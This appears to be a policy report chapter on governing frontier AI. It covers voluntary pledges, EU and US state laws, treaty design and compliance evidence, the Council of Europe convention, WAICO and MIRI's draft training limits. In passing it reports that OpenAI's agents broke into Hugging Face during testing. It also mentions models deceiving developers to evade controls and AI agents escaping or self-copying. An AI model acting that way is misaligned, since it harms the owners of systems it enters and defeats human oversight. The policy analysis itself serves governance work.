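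The OECD runs the scheme and publishes every report in full. Its staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They don't check whether the answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The OECD can remove an organisation whose actions don't match its report, but someone else would have to discover the mismatch first.

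On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a revised version. It is simpler, covers AI agents, and asks different questions of organisations that build models, build applications or merely use them. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school. Wider participation may spread good habits among small firms, which is the OECD's stated aim. But it does little to check the few companies that build frontier models, and a growing number of reports could easily be mistaken for progress on safety.

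It is too early to tell whether companies have kept the New Delhi commitments, because the usage data isn't due until June 2027. Even if companies report it through this scheme, the OECD's published checks would not be enough to show whether their figures were accurate.

### From pledge to law

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Index's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative. Parts of an alternative exist in the European Union, California and New York, which have all made the central Seoul promise, to write a safety framework, a legal duty. The US federal government still relies on voluntary cooperation.

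| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Duties since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed on 2 June 2026 |
| Safety framework | Developer gives it to the EU's AI Office | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | No duty |
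| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No duty |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but under the code it must give one to the AI Office if any of its models are among those that the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

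For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. The California fine is smaller but new, because under SB 53 a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. This also gives companies a reason to promise less, and it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

Both the EU code and California's SB 53 require companies to explain changes to their frameworks. Under SB 53, a company must publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change. The code requires companies to record how and why the framework changed and to get each update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both without listing every commitment it weakened, and proposes requiring such a list. So far there is no sign that SB 53 has made companies' accounts of their revisions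 clearer. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in the five since. Eight revisions are too few to conclude that the law made the accounts less clear.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. The California and New York laws cover four kinds of "critical safety incident", two of which require a death or injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The most relevant category is probably a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but that counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met either condition. An international agreement that borrows this definition should add unauthorised access to other people's computers.

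Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access, creates no such duties. It required officials to design the voluntary scheme by 1 August 2026 and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

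Under the order, government experts with access to a model can test its capabilities and safeguards themselves, which brings them closer to measuring the risk. This is an advantage over the two state laws, which rely mainly on documents that companies write. But a developer with something to hide can decline to give access, and some companies that take part may not do so freely. TechTarget questions how voluntary the system will be for companies that want government contracts.

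## Deciding whether an agreement should be legally binding

The European, Californian and New York laws bind companies that do business in those places. They create no duties between governments, so neither the United States nor China could rely on them if the other stopped testing its models. Governments that want binding duties to each other normally need a treaty. A treaty usually takes longer to negotiate than a summit declaration, and some governments may refuse to join. Whether a treaty is worth the trouble depends on how much being legally bound would change what governments do.

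### What legal force adds

A state that has ratified a treaty must carry it out in good faith, even if the treaty conflicts with its own laws or a later government dislikes it. If the state breaks the treaty and injures another state, it owes reparation, which can mean restoring what the other state lost or paying compensation. If it refuses to make reparation, the injured state may retaliate in proportion, for example by withdrawing trade concessions of equal value. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) add in *The Concept of Legalization* that legal force changes how governments argue. A government accused of a breach has to defend itself using the treaty's wording, purpose and exceptions, and can't simply reply that the treaty no longer suits it.

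Suppose the United States promised to tell Australia within 24 hours whenever an American AI agent entered an Australian computer system, but then waited a week to do so. If the promise was in a non-binding declaration, Australia could protest or reduce its cooperation. If it was in a treaty, Australia could also claim compensation for damage that an earlier warning would have prevented. Australia might still never collect, because an international court can hear the claim only if both states have accepted its authority.

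As a rule, only an injured state can make such a claim. This is a problem for AI safety because a government that lets a company skip a test for dangerous capabilities may not have injured another state yet. Drafters can avoid this problem by giving every party to the agreement the right to make a claim.

Ratification involves legislatures, which makes it harder for a government to commit to an agreement. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. But legislatures can also turn a treaty into domestic law, which matters for frontier AI because treaties usually place obligations on states, not companies. A treaty would affect OpenAI, for example, mainly through American law.

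### A binding text can be vague

Abbott and his colleagues distinguish three features that people often conflate when they call an agreement "strong". Obligation is whether the text legally binds the parties, precision is how clearly it defines what they must do, and delegation is how much authority they give to a court or other outside body to interpret and apply the rules. Each can be high while the others are low. The first four examples below are theirs, and the last two apply the same distinctions to AI texts.

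| Text | Legally binding? | Precise? | Outside body with authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Vienna Convention on ozone, 1985 | Yes | No | Very little |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | No | Fairly | Very little |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | No | Partly | None |
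| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | None |

Governments have several ways to weaken a binding text. The UN's climate convention asks states to act only after considering their own "development priorities, objectives, and circumstances". Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues think that vague wording is usually deliberate.

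Vagueness does more damage in a treaty than in a national law. A legislature can forbid reckless driving without defining it, because courts will work out the meaning case by case. Few treaties have such a court, so each government mostly interprets its own duties. If a treaty said that parties "shall ensure appropriate oversight of advanced AI", each government could decide that its own oversight was appropriate. Breaches of a voluntary promise to report certain incidents within 24 hours would be much easier to detect.

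### The case for each form

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a voluntary text, since a summit can agree on one in a single meeting. Treaties can be quick too. The Paris Agreement on climate change entered into force less than 11 months after states adopted it in December 2015, and the Montreal Protocol entered into force about 16 months after it was signed. But at the pace the Scientific Panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete would double two to four times in 16 months.

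Voluntary texts can also attract more states, as when 90 countries, including the United States, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. But legal force doesn't by itself keep countries out, since every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol. The New Delhi text probably attracted so many countries because it committed them to so little.

Governments and companies may make bolder promises when failure carries no legal penalty. For example, the companies that promised in Seoul to hold back dangerous models probably would not have accepted that promise as law. One objection is that a bold promise is worth little if it is easy to break. Several of the companies have since weakened their own versions.

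Voluntary texts are easy to revise, which is probably the best argument for them in a field that changes as fast as AI, though it also lets companies quietly lower their standards. Treaties can also allow for change by putting technical details in an annex. For instance, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying it again.

The main argument for a treaty is that a government's promises are more credible when it accepts legal duties and penalties for breaking them. Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose soft law, or leave out monitoring and dispute settlement, when these choices make their promises less credible. Part of the explanation may be that punishment hurts everyone, including the state that imposes it. A trade sanction, for example, hurts that state's own consumers, so governments may prefer a weaker agreement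 with a few more breaches.

Treaties should also last longer, because they bind later governments. But most treaties allow states to leave. According to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*, the United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2025 and left a year later. A year's notice helps, but it would do little to reassure a rival that had stopped a training programme in return for an American promise.

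Finally, a treaty can put rivals on equal terms, which should reduce the pressure to skip safety tests. This argument is strong if the rivals join and comply. If one cheats undetected, the treaty slows only the honest parties, who might have been better off without it.

### Do treaties work?

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest statistical study of this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In an account for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says his team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reports that only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and that they covered 53 treaties.

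Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that showed promise outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties from smaller forums tended to do better. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from signing than from ratification or entry into force, which suggests that the negotiations and the public promise may matter more than the legal duty.

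The finding on trade fits other research. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a working paper that combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, finds a positive effect on average, though the estimates vary widely. Trade agreements probably have an advantage over other agreements because a breach hurts particular exporters, who notice it quickly and press their government to retaliate.

Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they have enforcement mechanisms. This goes further than their evidence allows. They compared treaties with having no treaty, not with voluntary pledges, so their results can't show that a declaration would have done better. An average effect of zero can also hide a few successes. States choose which treaties to join, so it is hard to separate a treaty's effects from the reasons for joining it. The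 study links the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse outcomes, including more child labour, but nearly every country has ratified it, which leaves few others for comparison. The result on enforcement is more useful to a negotiator because it agrees with an older argument based on different evidence.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made that argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties without the threat of punishment. These scholars blamed most breaches on unclear rules, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended technical help, better ways to settle disputes and more transparency.

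Downs and his co-authors agreed that compliance was high but thought it might mean only that states avoid demanding treaties. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before if it has switched to easier music. They therefore wanted to know a treaty's "depth", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

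States are more tempted to cheat on deeper treaties, so these treaties need stronger punishment for violations. In one model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

The historical cases mostly fit this pattern. The 1972 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union left the number of their land-based missile launchers roughly unchanged. The more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and states broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced.

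Oil tankers provide a clearer test because the rules changed. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged at least three times the limit and sometimes over 30 times. A new agreement in 1978 required special ballast tanks, which any port inspector could see, and let ports detain ships without them. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive. The new rules made breaches easier to detect and more costly, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered more.

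Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than punishment or dispute settlement. They also accept that some deep cuts in nuclear weapons had little formal enforcement, though the end of the Cold War explains much of that. For AI, their main warning is that compliance scores, such as the G7 members' 80% average, are hard to interpret without knowing how much each promise required of them.

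### Montreal and Paris

People often cite the Montreal Protocol as the treaty that worked and the Paris Agreement as the one that didn't. States negotiated the Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which damage the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. They began with the vague Vienna Convention in 1985 and added the precise Protocol two years later. The Protocol set limits for named chemicals by fixed dates and restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty. A fund later helped poorer countries comply.

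The parties have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. Ozone loss varies from year to year with the weather, which made it greater in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American weather agency, considers the long-term recovery on track.

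It is less certain how much of this the treaty caused. Downs and his co-authors cite research suggesting that the Protocol formalized cuts that countries were already willing to make, and they point out that most of the early reductions came before ratification. The original 1987 text is consistent with this, since it required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs. But companies may also have cut early because they expected the rules. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, so the argument is weaker for the amended treaty than for the original.

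The Paris Agreement is also a treaty. It obliges each party to submit a climate target and report on its progress, but each state chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Even if countries fully met their current pledges, emissions would fall by only 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. Keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C to the lowest level that the UN Environment Programme still considers possible would require a 45% cut, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments meet their targets for 2030 and 2035.

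There is still a reasonable case for the Paris Agreement. The UN Environment Programme found in 2025 that projections of warming had fallen significantly over ten years, though changes in method make comparisons difficult. IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap But Gap Remains Large* reports that the share of global emissions covered by net-zero pledges rose from zero in 2015 to about 70%. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would have produced some of this progress without any agreement.

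Tougher legal terms would probably not have made the Paris Agreement as successful as the Montreal Protocol. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding numerical targets for rich countries' emissions, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Ozone depletion and climate change are very different problems. A small number of companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes, while whole economies depend on fossil fuels. Anyone with the right instruments can also detect CFCs in the air, which is how scientists have found unexplained new emissions. This monitoring has to be maintained, however, and the network that tracks the ozone layer is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

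### When cheating pays

In a simple model, a state gains 10 units by secretly breaking an agreement and loses 30 if others catch it. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, its average gain from cheating is 10 − 30*p*, which is positive when *p* is below one third. More generally, the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the loss from getting caught in order to deter cheating.

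The table varies the numbers. The assumed penalty is 30 for breaking a treaty and 12 for breaking a pledge, because a treaty allows legal retaliation and breaking one does more harm to a state's reputation. Another assumption is that journalists, whistleblowers and spies would catch 10% of cheats, and that inspectors would raise this to 60%.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Cost if caught | Detection must exceed | Average result of cheating without inspectors | Average result with inspectors |
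|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge, small temptation | 1 | 12 | 8% | −0.2 | −6.2 |
| Pledge, moderate temptation | 10 | 12 | 83% | +8.8 | +2.8 |
| Treaty, moderate temptation | 10 | 30 | 33% | +7 | −8 |
| Treaty, large temptation | 40 | 30 | Impossible | +37 | +22 |

When the temptation to break an agreement is small, a pledge is enough and inspectors would be a waste of money. When the temptation is moderate, the agreement needs to be both a treaty and inspected. A state would gain 2.8 by breaking an inspected pledge and 7 by breaking an uninspected treaty, but lose 8 by breaking an inspected treaty. This may help explain why Hoffman's team found no benefit from transparency by itself, since exposure doesn't deter states if it has few consequences.

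When the temptation is large, a state would cheat even if it were certain to get caught. If inspectors catch 60% of cheats, the penalty would have to exceed about 67 to deter it. Negotiators could try to raise the penalty that far, perhaps by giving members valuable benefits that they would lose by cheating. Otherwise, they should look for a narrower promise that is less tempting to break.

False alarms make deterrence harder, because a state that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accuse honest states 10% of the time, an honest state loses 3 on average. In the original example, the chance of catching a real cheat would then have to exceed 43%, instead of 33%, to deter cheating.

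If cheating gives a state a lasting military lead, the others may also discover the cheating too late to impose the penalty of 30. These numbers are invented, and no government knows its rival's real ones, but a negotiator who can't guess whether the gain from cheating is closer to 1 or 40 isn't ready to choose a legal form.

The model also assumes that a government decides to cheat. Nobody at OpenAI decided that its AI models should break into Hugging Face, and no penalty can deter a breach that nobody chose. The threat of a penalty can make companies and governments take more care beforehand, but they also need good security and clear rules, as the Chayeses argued.

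### How far the lessons carry over to frontier AI

Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers. Inspectors therefore have fewer sites to watch, but it is also more serious when a producing country stays out of a treaty. The Paris Agreement continues without the United States, but a treaty on frontier models without the United States or China would not cover many of the systems it was meant to govern.

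Rapid change in AI weakens the case for copying the Montreal Protocol's fixed lists. CFCs have not changed since 1987, but developers can train a more capable model each year with the same amount of compute. A treaty that regulated training above a fixed compute threshold would gradually miss more of the dangerous models, so its parties would need a quick way to lower the threshold. They would also have to trust whoever proposed the change, which is easier with chemicals than with a technology that their companies and armies are competing to build.

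Voluntary commitments can reach private firms without waiting for national laws, which helps while governments are still negotiating. Companies also helped make the Montreal Protocol work, because some expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs. AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model, although a company that already tests thoroughly might welcome a rule that forced its rivals to do the same.

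The military value of frontier AI is the main reason to doubt that the encouraging evidence from trade applies to it. A country that breaks a trade agreement usually does so in public and can reverse course later. A secret lead in military AI could be worth far more than what a country gains by breaking a trade agreement, and a rival might be unable to undo it. The naval treaty of the 1920s is a closer precedent than the WTO for limits on military AI. Military value matters less for promises that don't limit a country's capabilities, such as a promise to warn others about an escaped AI agent.

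### A procedure for deciding

Negotiators should decide for each promise separately, because one agreement may contain some promises that need legal force and others that don't.

1. **Write the promise so that an outsider could tell whether a state had broken it.** If nobody can, agree on a declaration and fund the research needed to write something better. Making a vague promise binding would mainly add delay.
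2. **Estimate what each party would gain by breaking it in secret.** If the gain is close to zero, use a voluntary text and publish it quickly.
3. **Estimate the chance of detection without inspectors, and the cost of getting caught.** If the chance multiplied by the cost is larger than the gain even for a pledge, a pledge is enough. If it is larger only for a treaty, use a treaty without inspectors.
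4. **If neither is enough, add inspectors to the estimate.** If a treaty would now deter cheating, negotiate the inspections and penalties together with the promise. Leaving them for later could produce a treaty that binds only honest states.
5. **If cheating would still pay, don't sign that version.** Narrow the promise, raise the cost of breaking it or reduce the gain.
6. **Check who has to join and how the text will change.** A treaty should not enter into force until the states that matter most have ratified it. Put technical limits in an annex with a date for review.

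A promise to share methods for testing models would stop at the second step, since a government gains little by secretly withholding the methods. A promise to report escaped AI agents would probably reach the third step. The victim may discover the intrusion anyway, and a government that had kept quiet would then look as if it had planned an attack. The United States and China could therefore start with a pledge and turn it into a treaty if they wanted a right to compensation.

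A limit on training the most capable models would go at least as far as the fourth step. The temptation to break it could be very strong, and journalists and spies might miss a secret training run. Governments should put such a limit in a treaty with inspections, or wait until they can agree on one.

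## Drafting a treaty on frontier AI

A government that wants a binding limit on training can study two AI treaties, but neither limits how capable a model may be. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first for signature in 2024. China launched the second, the agreement creating WAICO, in July 2026. According to Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the UN is not discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Drafters would have to take much of their text from arms control and from proposals made outside government.

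### The parts of a treaty

A treaty's scope clause defines which systems, activities and actors the treaty covers. "Frontier AI" is too vague for this, so many proposals count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would therefore take about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. The scope should also include training and internal testing, because that is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Leaving out military AI makes a treaty easier to sign, but it would let an army train a model that the treaty forbids to everyone else.

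The clause on duties usually requires each state to pass laws that bind its companies. Drafters can require a result ("no AI agent shall enter computers in another state without permission") or a way of behaving ("each party shall require developers to test their containment before training begins"). Requiring a result protects victims better, but it's less fair to a careful government, which could break the treaty because of one company's accident.

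The verification clause should specify who may inspect which sites, how much notice they must give and what they may copy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one party can demand a short-notice inspection in another, and it goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 members of the Executive Council vote to stop it. No party used this right in the convention's first 25 years, probably because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation. An AI treaty would do better to rely on routine visits, which don't imply wrongdoing.

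Most large treaties create a conference of all the parties, a smaller council and a permanent staff. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, follow this pattern in a draft treaty. Under Article III, the conference would set policy, oversee the budget and elect the council. It could revise the treaty's annexes only on the council's recommendation, so governments would compete hard for council seats.

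Voting rules determine who can block a decision. Consensus gives every party a veto. With one vote per state and no vetoes, the United States and China would together have about 1% of the votes in a body of 193, and neither would accept limits on its laboratories set that way. A compromise would let each of the two block new limits but not inspections, since a state that could block inspections could hide its own violations.

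The choice of which ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force involves a similar trade-off. Requiring certain states to ratify protects early joiners from being bound while their rivals remain free, but it gives each required state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires 44 named states to ratify and is still not in force, 30 years after it opened for signature. An AI treaty could limit the states whose ratification is required for entry into force to the United States and China.

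The amendment clause should let the parties change technical limits more quickly than they can change the main text, as the Montreal Protocol does. The withdrawal clause should account for what a state could do during its notice period. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Three months is long enough to train a powerful model. A year's notice, with inspections until the last day, would give the other parties time to respond.

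### The Council of Europe's convention

Work on the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence began in 2019. The Council of Europe's members negotiated it with the EU and with outside countries including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, and presented it as the first binding international treaty on AI.

The convention's duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must keep AI activities in line with seven principles, including equality, privacy, accountability and reliability. If a city uses AI to decide who gets housing benefit and turns down a disabled applicant, she should be able to get enough information to challenge the decision, and to complain to an authority that can act. Governments must also repeatedly assess the risks of AI systems and prevent or reduce the harm they find. The convention doesn't list banned uses, so each government decides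 which, if any, to ban.

The convention's exemptions cover much of what matters for frontier AI. It doesn't apply to national defence. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also exempts research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could therefore argue that the convention didn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. That argument would be weaker for the Australian health database, because privacy is a human right.

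The convention always covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the convention's rules directly or take "other measures" that serve the same purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations on this point. Norway will apply the rules directly, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. A party that chose other measures and then did little would be hard to challenge. The parties will review each other's progress in a conference that can make findings and recommendations, but the convention does not provide for inspectors or fines.

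As of 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, and only the EU had ratified it. The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. France and Germany are not listed separately because the EU signed for its members. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, although Magliveras writes that nobody has.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The convention would enter into force about three months after four more ratifications. Fifteen signatories are member states, so it could get these without the United States, where ratification looks unlikely. Even then, it would bind few of the governments that have power over frontier developers.

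### The WAICO agreement

Twenty-nine states signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 signatories, 13 of which are African, so Africa is better represented than some early critics suggested.

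Magliveras goes through the agreement's clauses. In Article 2, WAICO gets four purposes:

- to develop human-centred AI that is available to all
- to expand cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment
- to narrow the AI divide
- to address AI's risks together

Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI. It also lists functions such as matching countries that need technology with countries that supply it, building capacity, aligning rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development.

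These clauses assign work to the organisation but contain very little about how its members must build AI. None of the provisions that Magliveras describes requires a state to test a model, report an incident or stop a dangerous release. Members' clearest duty is to pay annual contributions. If China becomes a party and a Chinese company then trains a model that can help design a biological weapon, it is hard to see which article China would have broken. The non-binding company commitments from Seoul contain more about the safety of frontier models than WAICO's binding treaty does.

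That could change if the members later agreed on stricter rules. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. But the functions he lists, such as aligning rules and sharing good practice, don't obviously give it the power to impose rules on members that object. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, raises the separate possibility that members with little technical capacity will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

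A Council of all the members makes WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. The Council sets each member's contribution using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. There are ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also earn money from projects and accept it from companies, individuals and outside governments. The Council must approve such gifts, and they may not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI company could still help fund the body that aligns AI standards, so the Council should publish every gift and its conditions.

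The Council first seeks consensus. If that fails, it can vote, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. A decision then needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting". At least 20 of the 29 members must therefore attend, and if exactly 20 attend and all vote, a decision needs 14 votes.

| Members | Must attend | Votes needed if only that many attend | Votes needed if all attend |
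|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras says 13 votes would be enough with 29 members and one vote with three, but these figures are lower than the rules he quotes imply. One vote could be enough in a meeting of two only if the other member abstained and WAICO, like many international bodies, didn't count abstentions as votes. His broader worry is still reasonable, because two governments could run an organisation with "World" in its name, and even with 29 members, 14 of them (48%) could carry a decision. But China has no formal veto, and if there were three members and all attended, the other two could outvote it.

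The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force, so the organization could begin with three members. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to do so. At that point, the agreement still needed two more ratifications to enter into force. Members can leave with at least a year's notice, but they must still pay what they owe.

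### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that were clear enough to apply and strongly enforced. Supporters included Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who now lead the Scientific Panel. The call left the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers gave examples of uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and behaviours, such as an AI system copying itself without permission.

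With less than four weeks left, governments have no such agreement and will almost certainly miss the target. After the Geneva Dialogue, several civil-society coalitions asked the co-chairs to put red lines in their summary, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They wanted to prohibit biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None of these prohibitions is among the four areas where the co-chairs saw governments converging.

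The United States and China have come closest to agreement on military decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding on military AI reported from Shenzhen would go further if China confirms it.

The target was probably unrealistic. The Council of Europe took five years to get from its first study to a convention with no list of prohibitions and no inspectors. The supporters of the call wanted a stronger agreement among a larger and more divided group of countries in 15 months. Their deadline may still have been useful, because governments can more easily ignore a campaign without one.

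Some red lines are also much easier to draft than others. "No AI system shall launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision" is fairly clear, though outsiders would struggle to verify compliance. A ban on AI that "enhances" biological threats is harder to apply, since even a model that explains basic biology helps a would-be attacker a little. Drafters would need to choose a baseline, such as how far untrained people get with an internet search, and set a limit on how much further the model may take them. A ban on "manipulative" design would also have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary advertising.

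### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft avoids some of these problems by limiting training itself. MIRI's researchers published it in 2025. That year, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in a book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so the draft would stop large runs well before that point.

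Under the draft, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³, and would monitor runs above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the earlier estimate, its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, over three times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train better ones by the usual methods.

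States would also have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. With such a low limit, breaking the ban using unregistered chips would be very slow, unless someone secretly combined many small groups. Many universities and ordinary businesses would also have to register their chips.

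The draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency to verify compliance and restrict research into more efficient training. Unlike WAICO's agreement, it is precise. But states would have to give up a great deal, so it is worth signing only for governments that believe continued progress is extremely dangerous. A government that took the danger seriously but thought it less likely might prefer a higher limit, with permission to exceed it after passing safety tests.

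### An inspection agency or a shared laboratory

Many proposals for an AI agency are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites for signs that a state is diverting material to weapons. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang argues for an AI organisation with a similar mix of tasks. It would set minimum safety standards, monitor compliance and transfer technology to poorer countries. Huang calls it WAICO, the same name as the organisation 29 states had agreed to create eight days earlier, but his version would have far stronger powers.

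Huang recognises that the IAEA took years to set up and that its members often deadlock. He recommends starting with a general framework convention and adding more demanding protocols when governments are ready, as happened with the ozone treaties. A treaty could then begin with a modest requirement, such as reporting incidents, and add limits on training later. But governments might sign the framework, claim success and never negotiate the protocols.

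Chips, like nuclear material, are physical, hard to make and possible to count. But enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find on a cloth wipe, whereas someone can copy a trained model onto a few hard drives and leave nothing behind. An AI agency would have to detect a forbidden model before or during training, because inspections could do little once a copy had leaked.

Other proposals would have countries build advanced AI together, often with CERN, the European physics laboratory, as the example. At CERN, a council of governments controls the budget, a scientific committee evaluates experiments, and members pay according to national income. A shared AI laboratory could work alongside private companies and give scientists from smaller countries access to expensive machines, which would spread skills but wouldn't slow down any company. Alternatively, it could be the only place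 in the world allowed to train models above a certain size, which would end the race between companies but make control of the laboratory enormously valuable.

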